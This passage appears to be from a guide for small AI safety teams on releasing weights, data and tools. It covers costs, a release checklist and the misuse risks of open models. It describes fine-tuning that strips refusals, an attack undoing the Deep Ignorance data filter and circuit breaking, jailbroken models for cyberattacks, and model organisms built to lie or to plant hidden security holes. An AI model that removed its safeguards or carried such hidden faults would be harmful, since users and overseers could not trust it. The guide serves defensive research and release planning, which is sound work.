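Storing a release usually costs little. Thirty fully fine-tuned models with 8 billion parameters take up 480 GB, which would cost about $24 a month at Runpod's storage price, and Hugging Face hosts many public models for free. The 154 checkpoints in the first table would cost about $108 a month. The extra data needed to resume training from each checkpoint would take up 12.9 TB and cost about $650 a month, which is a good reason to keep it for only a few of them.

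Software costs more because somebody has to keep changing it. New versions of other programs break old code, users report bugs, and researchers want to study new models. TransformerLens originally converted each model into a common format, so somebody had to write and test a conversion for every new family of models. Four hours of such work a week costs $10,400 a year at the $50 an hour used earlier.

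Research grants rarely cover the maintenance of released tools. An abandoned tool can endanger its users if an attacker finds a flaw that nobody is there to fix. The Federation of American Scientists' *Establish grant supplements for open science infrastructure security* describes the same problem across science, where grants pay for building shared tools but offer little for keeping them secure. It proposes adding money to existing grants for security work.

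Under the Alignment Project's rules, DSIT pays only for costs that fall within the funding period, and AISI excludes equipment bought mainly for use after the project. A team therefore can't charge the grant for bug fixes made after the funding period ends. DSIT can ask for a written plan to close the work or hand it to someone else, but the grant agreement doesn't require DSIT to pay for the handover. The team may also need permission to transfer anything it bought or developed with the grant.

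Schmidt Sciences lets recipients spend their awards on software engineers and cloud storage, and its trustworthy AI programme can provide engineers through a separate institute. This help is particularly useful to academic groups because their students often write the software and then graduate.

Otherwise, maintainers work unpaid, find an employer who lets them do the maintenance, or raise another grant. The roughly $18,000 that Manifund's regrantors gave TransformerLens in 2025 would pay for 360 hours at $50 an hour, or about 21 months at four hours a week. An average BlueDot rapid grant would pay for about 60 hours, enough to repair a small library once but not to maintain it.

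A tool may still survive in another form when nobody pays to maintain it. Lucid, a Google library for visualising what image-recognition models respond to, was written for the first version of the TensorFlow software. After researchers moved to newer systems, volunteers rewrote much of it for PyTorch under the name Lucent, which they could do because Lucid's code was public under an open licence. Regular updates might have avoided this work.

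A team that can't promise maintenance should say so, so that people know they are getting a record of an experiment rather than a supported product. It should also leave the release in a state that will last. It can record the exact version of every program the code needs and put a copy of the release in a research archive such as Zenodo, which CERN runs. It can also give another named group permission to take over maintenance.

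### A short release checklist

The lie detector team could prepare the following in about three days. At $400 a day for one researcher, that would cost $1,200, or 0.9% of the grant.

| Item | What to include | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Versions | exact versions of the code, software, data and models, with dates for API tests | a model or library can change while keeping the same name |
| Seeds | every random seed and the result for each | readers can repeat a run and see whether one lucky seed produced the finding |
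| Computing used | type of GPU, hours, API costs, and failed or abandoned runs | the next team can budget for the whole project, not just the final experiment |
| Model card | what the model or probe is for, how the team trained it, where it fails | users can tell whether it suits their task |
| Licence | one for each part, including the base model's | people know what they may copy, change and sell |
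| Contact | a lasting address, the person responsible and how long they will answer | users can report faults after the authors change jobs |

Hao and colleagues found that teams often neglect their records of computing use. The lie detector team should record its GPU hours each week, because it will struggle to reconstruct them after six months.

A model organism's card needs particular care because someone who finds the model on Hugging Face may not read the paper that explains why it lies. The team should state the fault in the model's name and in the first line of the card, and include a prompt that demonstrates it. For the probe, the card should give the layer the probe reads, the kinds of question it was trained on and its rate of false alarms. The card should also warn that a probe that scores well on trivia may not catch lies about anything else.

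## When releasing weights, data or tools could do harm

Most of what small safety teams publish is harmless. The harder cases are the weights of models with dangerous capabilities, data that contains dangerous answers, and tools for attacking computer or AI systems. A model card can warn honest users about a model's fault, but it won't stop someone who wants to exploit it.

Neither model weights nor papers can be recalled once published, but a reader still has to turn a paper into something that works, while someone who downloads weights already has a working system. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after outside evaluations found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with open weights. People download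 it from Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month, and OpenAI cannot recall those copies.

Companies can also ban people who misuse a model on their servers. Anthropic studied 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The developer of an open model usually can't see such activity, because people can run the model on their own machines.

Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but anyone with the weights can train a model further until it stops refusing. Casper and colleagues report that people have made thousands of open text models this way. Researchers have tried to build safeguards that survive such tampering, but when outsiders tested them, even the best lasted only several hundred updates to the weights.

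### Can developers leave dangerous knowledge out?

A model can't reveal information it never learned, even if it answers every question. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), a joint study by EleutherAI and AISI, tested this idea. The researchers trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. They trained one on the full text and others on text from which they had removed documents related to biological weapons.

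A program searched for about 6,000 terms. If a document contained at least two of them, the program either discarded it or passed it to a small classifier for a second check. The strictest filter removed 8.4% of the documents from the main stage of training.

The researchers tested the models' knowledge with multiple-choice questions on biology that is harmless in itself but related to weapons. On a harder version that didn't show the possible answers together, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their knowledge of other subjects hardly changed, though EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, a shorter account of the study, reports slight losses in general knowledge with the strictest filter.

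O'Brien and colleagues then attacked their own models by training them on 300 million tokens of text about the relevant biology, over 10,000 steps. The filtered models learned some of it but still scored below the unfiltered one. Another defence, circuit breaking, which trains a model to scramble its activations on dangerous topics, failed much sooner, and further training on ordinary Wikipedia text was enough to undo it.

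However, models trained on filtered data could still use dangerous information in the prompt, so a search tool could restore much of what the filter had removed. Circuit breaking helped with this, but no combination of defences withstood both further training and a prompt containing the answer.

The attack took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200s. Those 34 GPU-hours would cost about $150 at Runpod's price for the slightly older H100, which almost anyone could afford. Good training text may be harder to get. O'Brien and colleagues used an existing collection whose creators had spent more than $200,000 on their datasets and tests.

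Few small teams could repeat the study, because training one of these models takes about 15,800 H100-hours, or $69,000, by the formula used earlier. The filter accounted for less than 1% of the arithmetic, but it ran on 80 H100s for a day and a half, which would cost about $12,600. A team that fine-tunes somebody else's model can't filter the data that model was already trained on. It could instead start from one of the project's 18 released models, described in EleutherAI's *deep ignorance unfiltered*, though they are weaker than other open models of similar size.

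Other attempts at filtering have had mixed results. Casper and colleagues cite a test in which filtering the data for gpt-oss was ineffective. They conclude that filtering works better against knowledge of a whole scientific field than against habits such as toxic language. It is unclear whether filtering can work for hacking, because attackers and defenders need many of the same skills.

### Marginal risk

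Since safeguards can fail, a team has to consider what would happen if somebody removed them. The usual measure is marginal risk. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) define it as how much open models increase the risk of intentional misuse compared with closed models or existing technology, such as web search. A model that gives dangerous instructions may have a marginal risk close to zero if anyone can find the same instructions on Wikipedia.

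Kapoor and colleagues' method for assessing the misuse risk of open models has six steps. The analyst names the threat and the likely attacker, describes the risk that already exists, and lists the existing defences. The analyst then looks for evidence that open models add to the risk, considers how easily defences could adapt, and states the assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete.

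They also assessed two threats themselves. They found considerable marginal risk from sexual images made without the subject's consent, because people could adapt open image models to depict a particular person and run them on a laptop. They judged the marginal risk from automated searches for software flaws to be low. In February 2024, they knew of no evidence that attackers had successfully used open models for such searches, and defenders could use the same tools.

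On 24 November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted cyberattacks. It said attackers were combining automated hacking software with cheap, capable open models or with illegally resold access to other models (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The NCSC has also observed Russian hackers adapting and retraining open models, according to ITPro's *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms*.

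Attackers don't need the newest models. An analyst at the security company CrowdStrike said the company was tracking dozens of groups that increasingly leave decisions to AI agents. These groups use older open models, whose safeguards the analyst said are easy to overcome. *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026) describes an attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina in which an agent with very simple instructions found and exploited a flaw within 90 minutes.

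These reports show that attackers use open models, but not how much harm the models add. The NCSC said that none of the weaknesses was new, ordinary security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen, and the attacks were easy to detect. It gave no figure for how many of the attacks involved open models rather than resold access. Criminals can also buy jailbroken models and AI hacking services on underground markets, according to Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026).

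Open models make attacks cheaper. In AISI's tests on a simulated company network, a run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, the last two being open models. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5. DeepSeek V4-Pro didn't get as far, but an attacker could run it about 70 times for the price of one Opus run.

The NCSC noted that developers had originally designed the hacking software for red teaming, in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses before somebody else does. A safety team that publishes a tool for automatically breaking AI safeguards faces a similar risk that attackers will use it. Even a careful judgement at the time of release may become wrong later, and by then the team can't withdraw the tool.

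### Staged release since GPT-2

One response is to release a model gradually and watch for misuse. OpenAI made this approach well known in 2019 with GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. In February it released only a much smaller version, because it feared people would use the full model to mass-produce misleading text. It released two larger versions over the following months and the full model in November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse. By the earlier formula, training a model of that size would now cost about $820, so withholding it would achieve little.

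Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes a newer version of staged release, in which the developer gradually widens access to a single model. A few users get API access first, then the public gets monitored access. The developer can also let users fine-tune the model on its own servers, and may eventually publish the weights. The developer can stop at any stage if the evidence is worrying.

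Thinking Machines applied some of these ideas to its own open models, Inkling and Inkling-Small. It ran internal tests and gave four outside organisations early access to Inkling. It also trained versions that would comply with harmful requests, to see what the models could do without their safeguards. These versions performed about as well as existing open models on tasks involving cyberattacks and biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. The company concluded that releasing the weights was unlikely to add material risk.

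Testing a model with its safeguards removed is good practice. Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open model, gpt-oss, whose developers had reported doing this before release. But the Thinking Machines post gives conclusions without scores. The company was also judging its own product, and it sells the kind of hosted fine-tuning it recommends as a middle stage.

Comparing each release only with existing open models also allows small increases in capability to add up. Suppose ten developers in turn each release a model that is 5% more capable than the last. Each can truthfully call its own addition small, but together they raise capability by 63%. The baseline is already high. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, found that GLM-5.2 had cyber capabilities similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model released about four months earlier. Thinking Machines accepts that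 a model's not advancing the most dangerous capabilities isn't enough to justify releasing it, and has not yet published its conditions for moving from one stage to the next.

### Working through a release

A small team can use a shorter version of the marginal-risk method:

1. Write down what a person could do with the release that they could not do the day before. "Misuse AI" is too vague to test.
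2. Name the person who might do it. A government laboratory may not need the team's help, while someone with little training may not be able to use it.
3. Find the closest models, datasets and tools that are already public, and compare the release with them.
4. Work out what defenders gain and whether they would act on it before an attacker did.
5. Identify the smallest release that would let other researchers check the result and build on it.

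The table applies these steps to three typical projects.

| | Sparse autoencoders for a public model | Model organism, 8 billion parameters | Harmful prompts with answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| New ability | find and alter the model's features more easily | use a faulty model without having to train one | follow the answers or train a model on them |
| Likely misuser | someone removing safeguards | someone passing the model off as normal | someone without expert knowledge |
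| Already public | the model and simpler ways to remove its refusals | the base model and the training method | similar prompts and some of the answers |
| Gain for defenders | better ways to study and monitor the model | a realistic test for lie detectors | a test of refusals and filters |
| Sensible release | everything | depends on the fault | prompts and scores, with answers restricted |

The autoencoders are the easiest case, and the team should publish them, as Google did with Gemma Scope. They might help someone find the features involved in refusing a request, but people already have easier ways to remove refusals. If the team has discovered which features strengthen a dangerous skill, it could leave out the labels for those features and still release the autoencoders.

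The risk of releasing the model organism depends largely on what the team trained it to do. A model that lies about trivia has no dangerous new skill, and anyone could make one for about $60 at the prices used earlier. The main danger is that somebody will use it without knowing about the fault. Casper and colleagues warn that open models pass through many hands, which creates more chances for one person to introduce hidden harmful behaviour. A fraudster could also remove the warnings from the model's name and card.

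The team should usually release this model's weights. If the team instead trained a model to give working advice on weapons, it should keep the weights private and report the scores. A model that writes code with hidden security holes poses a risk between these two. The team could release its weights to researchers who ask for them and explain what they plan to test.

The prompts and answers need the most care, even though the file may be only a few megabytes. If the answers are correct, they are instructions for causing harm. An attacker could also train a model on them to restore knowledge that its developer had filtered out, and O'Brien and colleagues think obtaining such data may be the attacker's main difficulty. Most researchers who test refusals need only the prompts and a way to score the responses.

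O'Brien and colleagues also restricted some of the biology materials from *Deep Ignorance*. The test questions are public, but researchers have to register to download the related papers. The team released its models and code but withheld the documents that the filter had removed, citing an abundance of caution. Those documents came from text collections that others could obtain, so withholding them probably made misuse less convenient but not impossible.

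### Middle options and their costs

Vetted access lets a team share weights or data with people it trusts. Checking 100 requests at 15 minutes each would take 25 hours and cost $1,250 at $50 an hour, and somebody has to keep answering requests after the grant ends. A team in a hurry may approve people from famous universities and turn away independent researchers, who are harder to check. One careless recipient can defeat the restrictions by sharing a copy. Kapoor and colleagues cite Meta's first LLaMA model, released in 2023, as an example of how hard such restrictions are to enforce.

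Delaying a release is useful only if somebody uses the time. AISI describes the gap between closed and open models as time for defenders to prepare. Similarly, a team that has found a way around a safeguard might wait three months while developers fix it. But if the project lasts six months, the wait could leave the team without a public result when it applies for its next grant. Another group may also publish first.

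Telling the affected developer first is a common practice in computer security. It works well for a flaw in a closed model, which the company can fix for all users at once. The developer of an open model can only improve the next version and warn people about the old one. A small team may have trouble reaching the right person, or may worry about losing access to the company's models. The team should give a publication date in its first message, so that the company can't delay the paper indefinitely by not replying.

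A team can also publish results without weights, but then other researchers have to trust its measurements. The team could let them submit tests for it to run. Keeping an 8-billion-parameter model online on a 48 GB card would cost about $500 a month, while running it for 20 hours a month would cost about $14. The time needed to check submitted code and return the results is a larger burden than the computing bill.

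Technical methods of partial release are less practical. A developer could keep some layers of a model on its own server, but researchers don't yet know how easily users could reconstruct them. Another method lets people use a model while it stays encrypted. Casper and colleagues report that this currently works only for models with tens of millions of parameters, less than a hundredth the size of the model in the example here.

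### Research that speeds up AI in general

Some safety researchers worry that their work could do harm even if nobody misuses it. If it makes AI more capable or easier to sell, companies may build dangerous systems sooner, before anyone knows how to control them. Training models on human ratings is the usual example. Researchers developed the method partly to make AI follow people's intentions, and companies later used it to turn language models into popular chatbots.

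Interpretability could have a similar effect if it showed companies how to train models more cheaply. Tests of dangerous abilities can also do harm if developers try to raise their models' scores on them. Thinking Machines complains that developers often treat simulated cyberattacks as just another benchmark to improve on, and that some researchers celebrate the gains as milestones.

The counterargument is that a company with hundreds of researchers would soon find most of these improvements itself. A small team's paper might bring an improvement forward by a few weeks, while the safety benefit could last for years. It is also hard to design a useful safety method that has no commercial value, and companies are more likely to adopt methods that improve their products. Neither side has good measurements, because nobody can observe how quickly AI would have advanced without a particular paper.

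A team can at least compare the two effects within its own project. *Deep Ignorance* seems unlikely to have accelerated AI much, because its main result was a way to make models know less. For cybersecurity, Thinking Machines Lab suggests training a model in defensive skills and measuring how much it improves at both defence and attack. If it improves equally, the team has less reason to call the training method defensive.

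Some groups keep research private because of this worry. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studied the theory of aligning very advanced AI, announced in 2018 that it would not publish most of its new research by default. This policy avoids giving ideas to companies, but it also prevents outsiders from finding mistakes and makes it hard for donors to judge the group's progress. Young researchers at such a group may also have no papers to show their next employer.

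Secrecy can also slow safety research. EleutherAI argues that the effectiveness of filtering training data went unstudied for so long partly because few outsiders could afford to train models. Companies had the money, but they kept their methods private because of competition and fear of copyright lawsuits. Keeping methods private for safety reasons could have the same effect.

A small team could publish by default and list the few kinds of result it would hold back, such as working attack instructions or a method that makes training much cheaper. It should write the list before it has results, because a researcher with an exciting finding has a strong incentive to decide that it is safe to publish.

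### Openness by default or caution?

Research on open weights has produced important safety findings. Thinking Machines points out that researchers had to study the weights directly to learn how shallow refusals are, and Casper and colleagues credit the release of DeepSeek R1 with enabling independent safety research on a near-frontier model. Restrictions reliably make such work harder, especially for people without a well-known employer. If attackers already have open models that Lawfare calls "extremely useful" for cyberattacks, they gain almost nothing from a small team's 8-billion-parameter model.

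The argument for caution is that a team can't undo a release, whereas if it wrongly withholds a model, it can still release it later. A released model may also become more dangerous as other people build better software around it, as happened with the older models that attackers now use. Strangers bear most of the harm from a release, even though the team gets the credit if it is popular. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* therefore recommends stricter conditions for more advanced systems.

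The two sides disagree on several factual questions. One is how much attackers gain beyond what they already have, which the NCSC's reports don't settle. Another is whether defenders benefit sooner than attackers. Kapoor and colleagues assumed in 2024 that defenders would keep better access to the best tools for finding flaws, but the NCSC's David Chismon recently warned that AI was likely to help attackers more in the short term. The two sides also disagree about whether safeguards can be made durable and whether restricted access gives outside researchers enough to work with.

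Most of this dispute concerns models far more capable than anything a small team trains. For code, autoencoders and most small model organisms, even a cautious person should usually favour release, because similar or more dangerous things are already public. The exceptions are projects that collect rare dangerous knowledge or make a difficult attack easy. In those cases even a small release can be dangerous, because a short file can contain the one step an attacker was missing.

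### Who decides in a team of three?

In a three-person nonprofit, the people who decide whether a release is safe are usually the ones who want to publish it. A university may not provide much more oversight, because its ethics board mainly protects study participants and may never review a dangerous dataset that doesn't involve any.

When each team decides for itself whether to release something, the least cautious team tends to determine the outcome, as happens when regrantors decide alone. If five teams make the same dangerous discovery, and each independently has a 20% chance of wrongly judging it safe to publish, the chance that at least one publishes is about 67%. A team that suspects others have made the same discovery should try to talk to them before assuming that withholding it is pointless.

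The team could write its answers to the five steps on one page and send them to two outsiders, one who knows the dangerous subject and one who has no stake in the paper's success. Paying each of them for two hours at $100 an hour would cost $400, or 0.3% of the lie detector team's grant. Any team member or reviewer could have the right to delay the release by a month while the team looks for a safer version. The team should also agree in advance how it will make the final decision, because requiring unanimous approval would let one overly cautious person block the release permanently.

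Funders rarely seem to assess for their grantees whether a release could do harm. When a funder considers harm at the proposal stage, the model or dataset doesn't exist yet, and no major funder appears to have published a rule requiring a second review just before release.

Open-source grant conditions, like the Foresight Institute's, push teams toward release. A team that expects to produce harmful answers or a dangerous model should ask for a written exception before it accepts the money.
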